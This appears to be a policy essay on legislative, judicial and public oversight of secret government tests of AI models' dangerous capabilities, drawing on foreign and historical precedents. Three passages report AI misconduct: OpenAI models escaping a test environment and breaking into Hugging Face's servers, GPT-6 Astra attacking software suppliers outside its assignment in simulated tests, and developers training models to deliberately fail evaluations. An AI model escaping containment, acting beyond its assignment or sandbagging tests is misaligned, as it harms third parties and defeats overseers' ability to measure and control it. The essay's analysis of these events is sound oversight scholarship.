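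In June 2024, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians reported that some Canadian politicians had knowingly helped foreign states interfere in politics, but it could not publish their names. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused a security clearance to read the full report because he thought it would stop him from speaking freely. Two other party leaders got clearances and read it. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before. The public had no way to judge between them. A secret report on dangerous AI models could easily lead to the same kind of dispute.

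### Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel

The Bundestag, Germany's lower house, elects the Parliamentary Control Panel from its own members. The government has no say in the choice, but the majority can exclude its opponents because each candidate needs the votes of more than half of all members. In 2025, candidates from the far-right AfD and the Left Party did not get enough votes.

The panel oversees the three federal intelligence services. The government must tell it about their general activities and about events of particular significance, without waiting for a request. Members can demand files, question staff and visit the services. The government can refuse for a few reasons, such as protecting a source, but must explain its refusal. The panel would oversee a model test by the foreign intelligence service, but not one by the Federal Office for Information Security, a civilian agency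 that works on the security of AI.

Members of Germany's parliamentary oversight panel must keep its discussions secret. They can publish an assessment of a particular event if two-thirds of those present agree, and any member may then add a dissent, but they must still protect the underlying secrets. Two-thirds of the panel can also take a dispute over access to the Federal Constitutional Court, so German legislators have a clear way to seek the kind of ruling that American courts have avoided. A governing coalition that holds more than a third of the panel's seats can block such a referral.

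Germany's oversight is weak on allies' secrets too, because the government has to share only information that its intelligence services are free to pass on. After Edward Snowden's leaks, a separate Bundestag inquiry asked for a list of search terms that the NSA had given to German intelligence. The United States had not consented to its release, and the government instead let a retired judge read the list and report on it. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the inquiry could not have the list itself, because handing it over could damage cooperation with the Americans.

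### How a British court hears secret evidence

Where a US judge would usually read secret evidence without the other side, a British court can use a closed material procedure, in which a lawyer with a clearance argues for the side that is shut out. Suppose the British government bars an AI developer from public contracts because GCHQ found security flaws in code that its model wrote. Under the 2013 Act, which a procurement law has applied to some contract disputes since February 2025, the case could run like this:

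1. The minister asks the court to allow secret evidence. The minister must first have considered public interest immunity, a claim that would take the evidence out of the case altogether. The developer can also apply, and the judge can act without an application.
2. The judge checks that someone would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice".
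3. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate to represent the developer's interests. The two can talk freely at this stage, so the engineers can explain their model and guess what GCHQ may have found.
4. The special advocate reads the secret evidence. After that, they cannot discuss the case with the developer unless the judge permits it. The government sees any request for permission and can object.
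5. The special advocate argues in a closed hearing that the developer should see more. The judge must protect anything that would damage national security if disclosed, but must consider ordering a summary.
6. The judge hears the rest of the case, partly in private, and may give a secret judgment as well as a public one.

The government can withhold material even without the judge's permission. But the judge can then stop the government from relying on the point the material concerns, or require it to make concessions, so the government may lose the case by keeping its secret.

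The Act only requires judges to "consider" a summary. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) established a firmer duty. The case concerned three terrorism suspects whom the government had confined to their homes for much of each day. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the men had to know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. General assertions were not enough if the case against them depended decisively on secret evidence. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European Court of Human Rights had recently ruled the same way, though he thought its ruling was wrong.

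The duty does not cover every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that an immigration officer who had lost his clearance had no automatic right to such a summary in his discrimination claim. Companies may be entitled to one, however. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied the *AF* rule to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial system over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme.

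The bank eventually won in the Supreme Court in 2013. The justices held a closed session because the government insisted that they needed to read a secret judgment, but they found that the judgment made no difference. They set the ban aside, mainly because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a problem common to Iranian banks. A developer could likewise argue that it had been singled out if its rivals' models wrote equally flawed code.

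### What special advocates say goes wrong

Special advocates have been among the procedure's strongest critics. In 2011 more than 50 of them opposed the government's plan to extend it to ordinary civil cases, calling it inherently unfair. They said the ban on communication was their biggest practical handicap, and that they rarely asked for permission to speak to the person they represented because asking could reveal their thinking to the government.

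They also complained that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses, that the government disclosed material too late, and that some evidence was third-hand hearsay from sources they could not identify. Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who later reviewed the procedure, heard that they needed more support and better access to past secret judgments. The Act required his review to cover the procedure's first five years, which ended in 2018. The government published it in 2022.

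These problems would matter a great deal in an AI case. Suppose GCHQ says the pattern of flaws looks deliberate. The developer's engineers might recognise it as a harmless quirk of the training data, but the special advocate cannot describe the pattern to them. An independent expert could help if the government agreed to grant a security clearance in time.

The ban on communication can be avoided. Lawyers for Canada's former intelligence review committee could question a complainant after reading the secret file, mixing sensitive questions with innocuous ones to avoid revealing what they knew. This takes skill, and a careless question could expose a source. Such questioning would be safer in a dispute about a model's behaviour than in one about an informant.

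### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply the most capable models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it. It must publish a list of the models it classes as posing "systemic risk", while protecting trade secrets. The US government has published no list of covered frontier models.

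Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. A commercial model is not exempt just because an army also uses it. But if French intelligence tested that model and found that it could disable a power grid, the Act would not require France to tell the Commission. Nor would France have to report a finding that Chinese spies had stolen the model's weights, although the developer might have to report the theft as an incident.

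Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national regulators to protect developers' confidential information, including trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security interests. They can still exchange information and issue warnings, so a regulator could warn hospitals about a dangerous model without publishing the developer's test files.

The European Parliament can question the Commission, and agreements between the two institutions let selected members read some confidential documents under secure conditions. Parliament has no comparable power over national governments. When it investigated the use of Pegasus spyware in 2022 and 2023, several governments cited national security and gave it little information. Members could learn a fair amount about the Commission's AI evaluations, but would depend on national parliaments to examine the intelligence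 agencies.

### What the United States could adopt

The British rule on refusals would be the easiest to copy. Congress could require an agency's head to sign a written notice whenever the agency withholds something an intelligence committee has requested. The president would keep the final decision, so the Justice Department would have little constitutional ground to object. The rule would not help with tests the committees had never heard of, so Congress would also need a regular count of the models tested.

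The United States could also adopt Canada's broad remit without a serious constitutional problem, because the Constitution lets each chamber of Congress organise its own committees. The House or Senate could put one committee in charge of secret AI findings from any department. The executive could still dispute what it had to hand over.

The United States would need a statute to use special advocates in civil suits over AI findings. Congress could model it on the secret surveillance court, which since 2015 has been able to appoint outside lawyers from a cleared panel. The executive would object if judges could force it to share secrets with a lawyer it did not trust. Britain deals with this by letting the government withhold the evidence if it concedes the point that the evidence bears on. Similarly, in American criminal trials, a judge can already dismiss charges if the government will not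 disclose classified evidence that the defence needs.

The company might also object, because a special advocate is better than nobody but worse than its own lawyer with a clearance, and the procedure could tempt agencies to use secret evidence more often. Congress could limit both risks by allowing a special advocate only when the company's own lawyer cannot safely see the material, and by guaranteeing a summary like the one in *AF*. Such a summary would go further than *Ralls*, which entitled the company in that case only to the unclassified evidence.

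Other features would fit poorly in the United States. A president who chose the members of a congressional committee, or edited its reports, would take over powers the Constitution gives to the House and Senate. Canada's waiver of immunity would conflict with the Speech or Debate Clause. In *United States v. Helstoski* (1979), the Supreme Court did not question either chamber's power to discipline its members, but it left open whether Congress could waive the clause's protection by statute. Germany's direct route to court would be uncertain, because federal judges could leave the dispute to the political branches even if Congress clearly invited them to resolve it.

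## Whether oversight can work without public disclosure

Intelligence committees, inspectors general and judges in closed court can read findings that the public cannot. Defenders of closed oversight say that the public chose or accepted these people to do that. Critics answer that overseers seldom discover problems on their own and usually learn of them from someone outside the government.

### Patrols and alarms

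The critics' point goes back to *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, in which the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee inspects a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens, companies and pressure groups the means to see what an agency does, complain about it and go to court, and steps in when they do.

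McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were sensible to prefer "fire alarms", meaning complaints from people who have been harmed, to "police patrols", meaning routine inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on work that harms nobody, and because they check only a sample, they miss some harmful work. People who have been harmed usually know it, and they collect the evidence at their own expense. Later scholars pointed out that committees also do a great deal of routine inspection that no complaint prompted, so legislators may rely on alarms less than McCubbins and Schwartz predicted.

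Secrecy prevents most "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders alert overseers to a problem. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, patients, doctors and rival manufacturers will complain. If the NSA finds that a model can break into water company networks and tells nobody, the water companies won't know there is anything to complain about. Overseers must then rely mainly on "police patrols", in which they look for problems themselves. One example is the Senate's study of CIA interrogation, which took almost six years. According to an analysis on the academic website E-International Relations, patrols of the intelligence agencies tend to depend more on individual members of Congress than on Congress as an institution. The analysis calls Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA the latest fire alarm, though leaking the material was probably a crime.

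Outsiders can still raise the alarm about AI models that are on sale, because anyone can test them, as GAO did with four chatbots. Outsiders cannot do the same for unreleased models or most threat findings.

### How deep a secret is

Kitrosser uses a distinction between shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, and deep secrets, which outsiders don't know exist. This distinction helps show when an alarm is possible. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced it in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) turns it into a scale for government secrets. A secret is shallower the more people know it exists, the more varied those people are, the more they know about it, and the sooner they learn of it. Variety can matter more than numbers, because ten officials from one unit may all overlook a legal problem that a single lawyer from another department would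 notice.

Pozen doubts that FOIA or the courts can do much about deep secrets, because a requester or plaintiff has to know roughly what to ask for. He prefers laws that make the executive disclose the types of activity it undertakes, its reasons and its legal authority, while keeping particular operations secret. He concedes that such reports are often too general for close scrutiny and usually arrive after the event. He also concedes that Congress cannot list in advance everything it will need to know.

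The AI testing framework is a fairly shallow secret on Pozen's scale, but the companies that submit to the tests seem to know more about the rules than the legislators who are supposed to oversee the testers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while Protect Democracy alleged in September that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules.

Condon, a law professor, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. The collection of Americans' phone records had features of both shallow and deep secrets, since the statute was public but the government's interpretation of it was not.

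### The phone-records programme

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The FBI needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978. The Chief Justice picks the court's 11 judges from the federal bench, and they hear the government's applications in secret. At the time, no lawyer argued against the government before them.

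In May 2006 the court accepted that phone companies' records were relevant in bulk, because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The companies then sent the NSA daily records of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not of what anyone said. The court renewed its approval roughly every 90 days. By the summer of 2013, 14 judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times, but none had written an opinion explaining why the statute allowed it.

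Congress had some access because, as Pozen notes, a 2008 law required the Attorney General to give four committees any decision in which the court significantly interpreted the surveillance statute. Members outside those committees depended on invitations. Before Congress voted on renewing section 215 in 2011, the Justice Department wrote a short classified description of the programme and asked the intelligence committees to let every member of Congress read it. The Senate committee invited all senators to do so. The House committee had invited all representatives in 2010, but in 2011 it offered briefings instead of passing the document on, so many newly elected representatives voted without a chance to read it. The renewal passed 72–23 in the Senate and 250–153 in the House.

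Senator Wyden had warned in 2011 about a secret interpretation of the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so in public. On 5 June the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Snowden had leaked.

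In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that the programme was unlawful. The American Civil Liberties Union had standing because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order was addressed to a Verizon company. Just over three months before the leak, the Supreme Court had ruled that the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* lacked standing because they had no evidence of this sort. The appeals judges also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing the law, since many members had not known about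 it.

Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month. It ended bulk collection under section 215 and left the records with the phone companies, which had to search them for particular people or accounts when the court ordered it. The Act also required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, redacted or summarized if necessary.

### What closed oversight caught

Closed oversight did catch violations of the programme's rules. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers that met a standard of reasonable suspicion. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had also been checking each day's new records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of those numbers, about 11%, had met the standard.

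Judge Reggie Walton, then on the surveillance court, wrote that the NSA had violated the safeguards "so frequently and systemically" that they had never worked effectively. The court imposed a real penalty in secret by requiring the NSA to get its approval for almost every search for about six months. But the court learned of the violations from the government, nearly three years after it first approved the programme.

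The secret process did much less to test whether the programme should exist. No surveillance judge is known to have refused to renew it, and the leaders of both intelligence committees supported it. Once the programme was public, opponents could argue about the meaning of "relevant", and others could check officials' claims about its value. Officials had at first credited NSA surveillance with helping in 54 terrorism cases. Most of those turned out to involve a different programme, aimed at foreigners.

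Defenders can reasonably reply that all three branches knew about the programme and approved it, and that the oversight board found no bad faith or misconduct. Seven weeks after the leak, the House voted 217–205 against cutting off the programme's funding. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York upheld it after hearing both sides. Snowden also exposed foreign operations that few Americans thought illegal, and some targets probably changed how they communicated.

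This reply is convincing about officials' motives but weaker on the legal question, because for seven years the judges deciding it had heard only the government's side. The programme's later history does not help the defenders' case either. The NSA had stopped using the narrower replacement by 2019, after technical problems, and Congress let the authority lapse in 2020.

Closed oversight of AI tests would probably have similar strengths. An inspector general or committee could find out that NSA staff had copied a developer's weights without permission. It would be less likely to challenge an assumption that everyone involved shared, such as that models should be tested for cyber capabilities but not biology.

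### The case for secrecy

Attackers can use a detailed account of how a model broke into a network to repeat the attack. Software companies often get 90 days to repair a flaw before the researcher who found it publishes the details, but a water company may need much longer to replace equipment it cannot switch off. Criminals could learn which model to buy and which product to attack even from a report with the technical passages removed.

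Test questions also lose their value once developers see them. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without becoming more capable. Under EO 14409 a developer might instead want a low score, because a high one brings government attention. It could train a model to fail the published questions while leaving the underlying ability intact, or aim for a score just below a published threshold. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

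Intelligence agencies have hacking tools and informants to protect, and a single date or place can identify a source. An adversary can also combine facts that look harmless separately, so officials may be right to withhold a detail even when they cannot point to any damage it would cause on its own.

The last argument against public disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. Developers take part in the framework voluntarily, and a company could stop if published test results revealed how it had trained its model or what it planned to release. The government would then have no findings to keep secret or to share. A mandatory testing law would weaken this argument, although officials would still need companies to explain how their models work.

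These are strong reasons to withhold test questions, methods, sources, company data and probably the exact threshold, but poor reasons to withhold the procedure companies use to submit models or the number of models the NSA has tested.

### The case for publishing

Most critics of the framework want its rules published but accept that some material has to stay secret. On 9 September, two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led an appeal asking the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of it, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

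One of the coalition's practical arguments is that smaller and open-source developers may have to meet standards that only their largest competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a report that the White House generally left these developers out of its discussions with companies. The coalition also argues that Congress needs to know how the voluntary scheme works to decide whether to write it into law.

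Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts more weight on enforcement. Rocco quotes him in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* as arguing that rules can restrain AI companies only if people outside those companies know them. If the rules are secret, a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a released model cannot tell whether the developer broke the rules, the government missed the flaw, or the rules never covered it, and so cannot know whether there is a violation to report.

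Protect Democracy adds an argument about safety research in its FOIA complaint. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reconstruction, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Researchers can now design tests for the same failure, but they do not know whether the government already runs such a test or whether its requirements conflict with theirs.

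The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was describing its own systems and had no foreign informants to protect. The case still shows that a company can publish a detailed account of a serious AI incident within about six weeks.

Hickok compares the AI tests with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where regulators combine published criteria with records that others can examine later. She also objects that EO 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. She overstates the secrecy when she says that nobody can use freedom of information requests to learn about the tests. The order does not suspend FOIA, although such requests have achieved little so far.

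She feared in June that civilian test results would also be kept from the public, after news that the administration had asked NIST's centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The centre still published a benchmark with Scale AI in October, but a benchmark is less informative than an assessment of a named model.

Congress can be too secretive as well. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the forums, and that the closed format was one reason the AI bills that followed failed. The second claim is hard to establish, because Schumer blames the Republicans for walking away and bills that Congress debates in public also fail.

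The comparison with the 9/11 Commission is more persuasive. The commission worked with some of the most sensitive US intelligence and still held public hearings.

The cases for and against public disclosure overlap more than the dispute suggests. Legal scholars have argued that rules should be treated differently from facts. *The Transparency Tax* (Woods 2018) accepts that transparency has drawbacks but concludes that the public can demand maximum transparency about the obligations that law imposes. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes as its first principle for reform that the scope of secret law should never be secret. By that standard, the government could keep its benchmark classified but would have to disclose what kinds of model and danger its secret rules cover.

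### Findings published without a recipe

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the sort of finding that the NSA keeps secret. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of software flaws. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

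The institute disclosed that the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected company. Readers learned how capable the model was, how it compared with an earlier one and how far to trust the result, but the published figures would not help anyone repeat the attack.

OpenAI disclosed less about its own finding. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The 2025 version of its safety framework had already defined that level to include, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

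The public can learn from a named level that a model has crossed a threshold, but not by how much. The UK institute provided some figures on 28 September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

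These publications weaken the claim that any useful account of a model's cyber capabilities must be secret. The NSA may not be able to publish as much, because its tests may use more sensitive flaws. The public still does not know whether the NSA reached the same conclusion about Astra as OpenAI.

### The bird flu papers

Scientists and governments had a similar dispute over biology in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Both teams had US government funding, and their work was unclassified. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

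In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions of two bird flu studies without the mutations and methods. Scientists and health officials who needed the missing details would get them privately. This approach, tiered disclosure, gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding.

The private tier was never created. Nobody had settled who would qualify, who would hold the details or how to pass them across borders. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board then reviewed revised versions and new information about the risks and benefits. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

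Full publication let laboratories that monitor bird flu look for the same mutations in the wild. So many people needed the details for this work that sharing them privately with a small group was impractical. Fewer people, mainly the manufacturer and whoever checks the repair, need the code a model used to attack a pump controller.

The US government is also better prepared for an AI finding than the flu board was. It already has clearances, secure rooms and committees that receive secrets, but it lacks a rule for who receives which AI findings and when.

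### One finding and four audiences

An example can show what such a rule might produce. All the numbers here are invented.

In March the NSA tests an unreleased model 40 times against a simulated water company. The model takes control of the pumps in 14 attempts with the developer's safeguards off and in two with them on. The best earlier model succeeded once in 40 attempts without safeguards. Nine of the 14 successes rely on an unrepaired flaw in a pump controller that 600 real utilities use. In the other five, the model independently finds a flaw that the NSA secretly exploits abroad.

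The controller's manufacturer and the 600 utilities immediately get a repair notice, which need not mention the model. The four audiences in the table get different versions of the finding.

| Audience | What it receives | When | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | One of six models tested this quarter passed the threshold. It took over a simulated utility in about a third of attempts without safeguards and one in 20 with them | After the repair, or within 90 days | Is the government finding serious dangers and acting on them? |
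| All members of Congress | The model's name, all the success rates, the earlier model's result and the developer's response | Within 30 days | Should the law require tests and safeguards? |
| Intelligence committees | The full report, including both flaws and the test records | Within 7 days | Was the test sound, and should the NSA keep its flaw secret? |
| A judge, if the developer sues over a ban | The full report and rival models' results; the developer gets an unclassified summary | When the agency files its evidence | Does the evidence justify treating this developer differently? |

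The safeguards work fairly well while customers use the model through the developer, but a thief who copied the weights could remove them. Members of Congress who compared the 14 successes with the two could therefore ask whether the developer's security was good enough for a model with the higher success rate.

The committees could ask whether the model found the NSA's flaw unaided in the five attempts that used it. If it did, criminals with a similar model might find the flaw too, and the case for telling the manufacturer would be stronger. The committees or the judge could also ask how precise the result was. With 14 successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 50%.

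The public version would let outsiders raise some alarms again. For example, if university researchers found that a second model, already on sale, did equally well on a similar test, they could ask whether it was among the six and, if so, why it had not passed.

Someone would have to check that the four versions agreed. Committee staff could compare the public statement with the full report, much as Judge Leventhal proposed for the wiretap memoranda in the AT&T case. The NSA could also publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short string of characters computed from the file, on the day the report was finished. Nobody can practically reconstruct a long report from its hash, but anyone who later receives the report can confirm that it has not changed. Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for flaws that Mythos Preview had found and software makers had not yet repaired. A hash would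 reveal later tampering but would not show whether the original report was accurate.

### When the tiers fail

The public tier can reveal more than officials intend. If only two developers submitted models in a quarter, a statement that one model had passed would nearly identify it. Officials could report once a year instead, but readers would learn of some findings only after the model was out of use. Officials could also ask the developer for permission to name the model, which may be easier to get when the company has already announced the danger.

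A harder case is a capability whose existence is dangerous to disclose. If a test showed that a model could break an encryption method that most banks use, disclosing that result, even without instructions, would let every rival laboratory and intelligence service know that the problem has a solution. Banks might need years to replace the method. In the flu dispute, too, other scientists learned that the experiments had succeeded when Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, months before they could read how he had done it.

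Some threat findings may be unsafe to disclose even in vague terms. If the NSA is watching a foreign intelligence service that has stolen a model's weights, even a vague public statement about a theft could alert the service that its theft has been detected. The developer may still need to know at once so that it can prevent a second theft.

Pozen offers rules of thumb for officials who feel they must hide a secret's existence. Hiding it is less objectionable when the officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and would cause severe damage by disclosing it. They should also acknowledge what they did as fully, widely and quickly as possible afterwards. The encryption finding might meet these conditions for a while. The government could tell the committees immediately and delay the public statement until banks had replaced the encryption method.

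The delay would need an end date, and someone outside the NSA would have to approve any extension. Even that might not be enough, because the surveillance court had to reapprove the phone-records programme about every 90 days and did so for seven years before the public found out.
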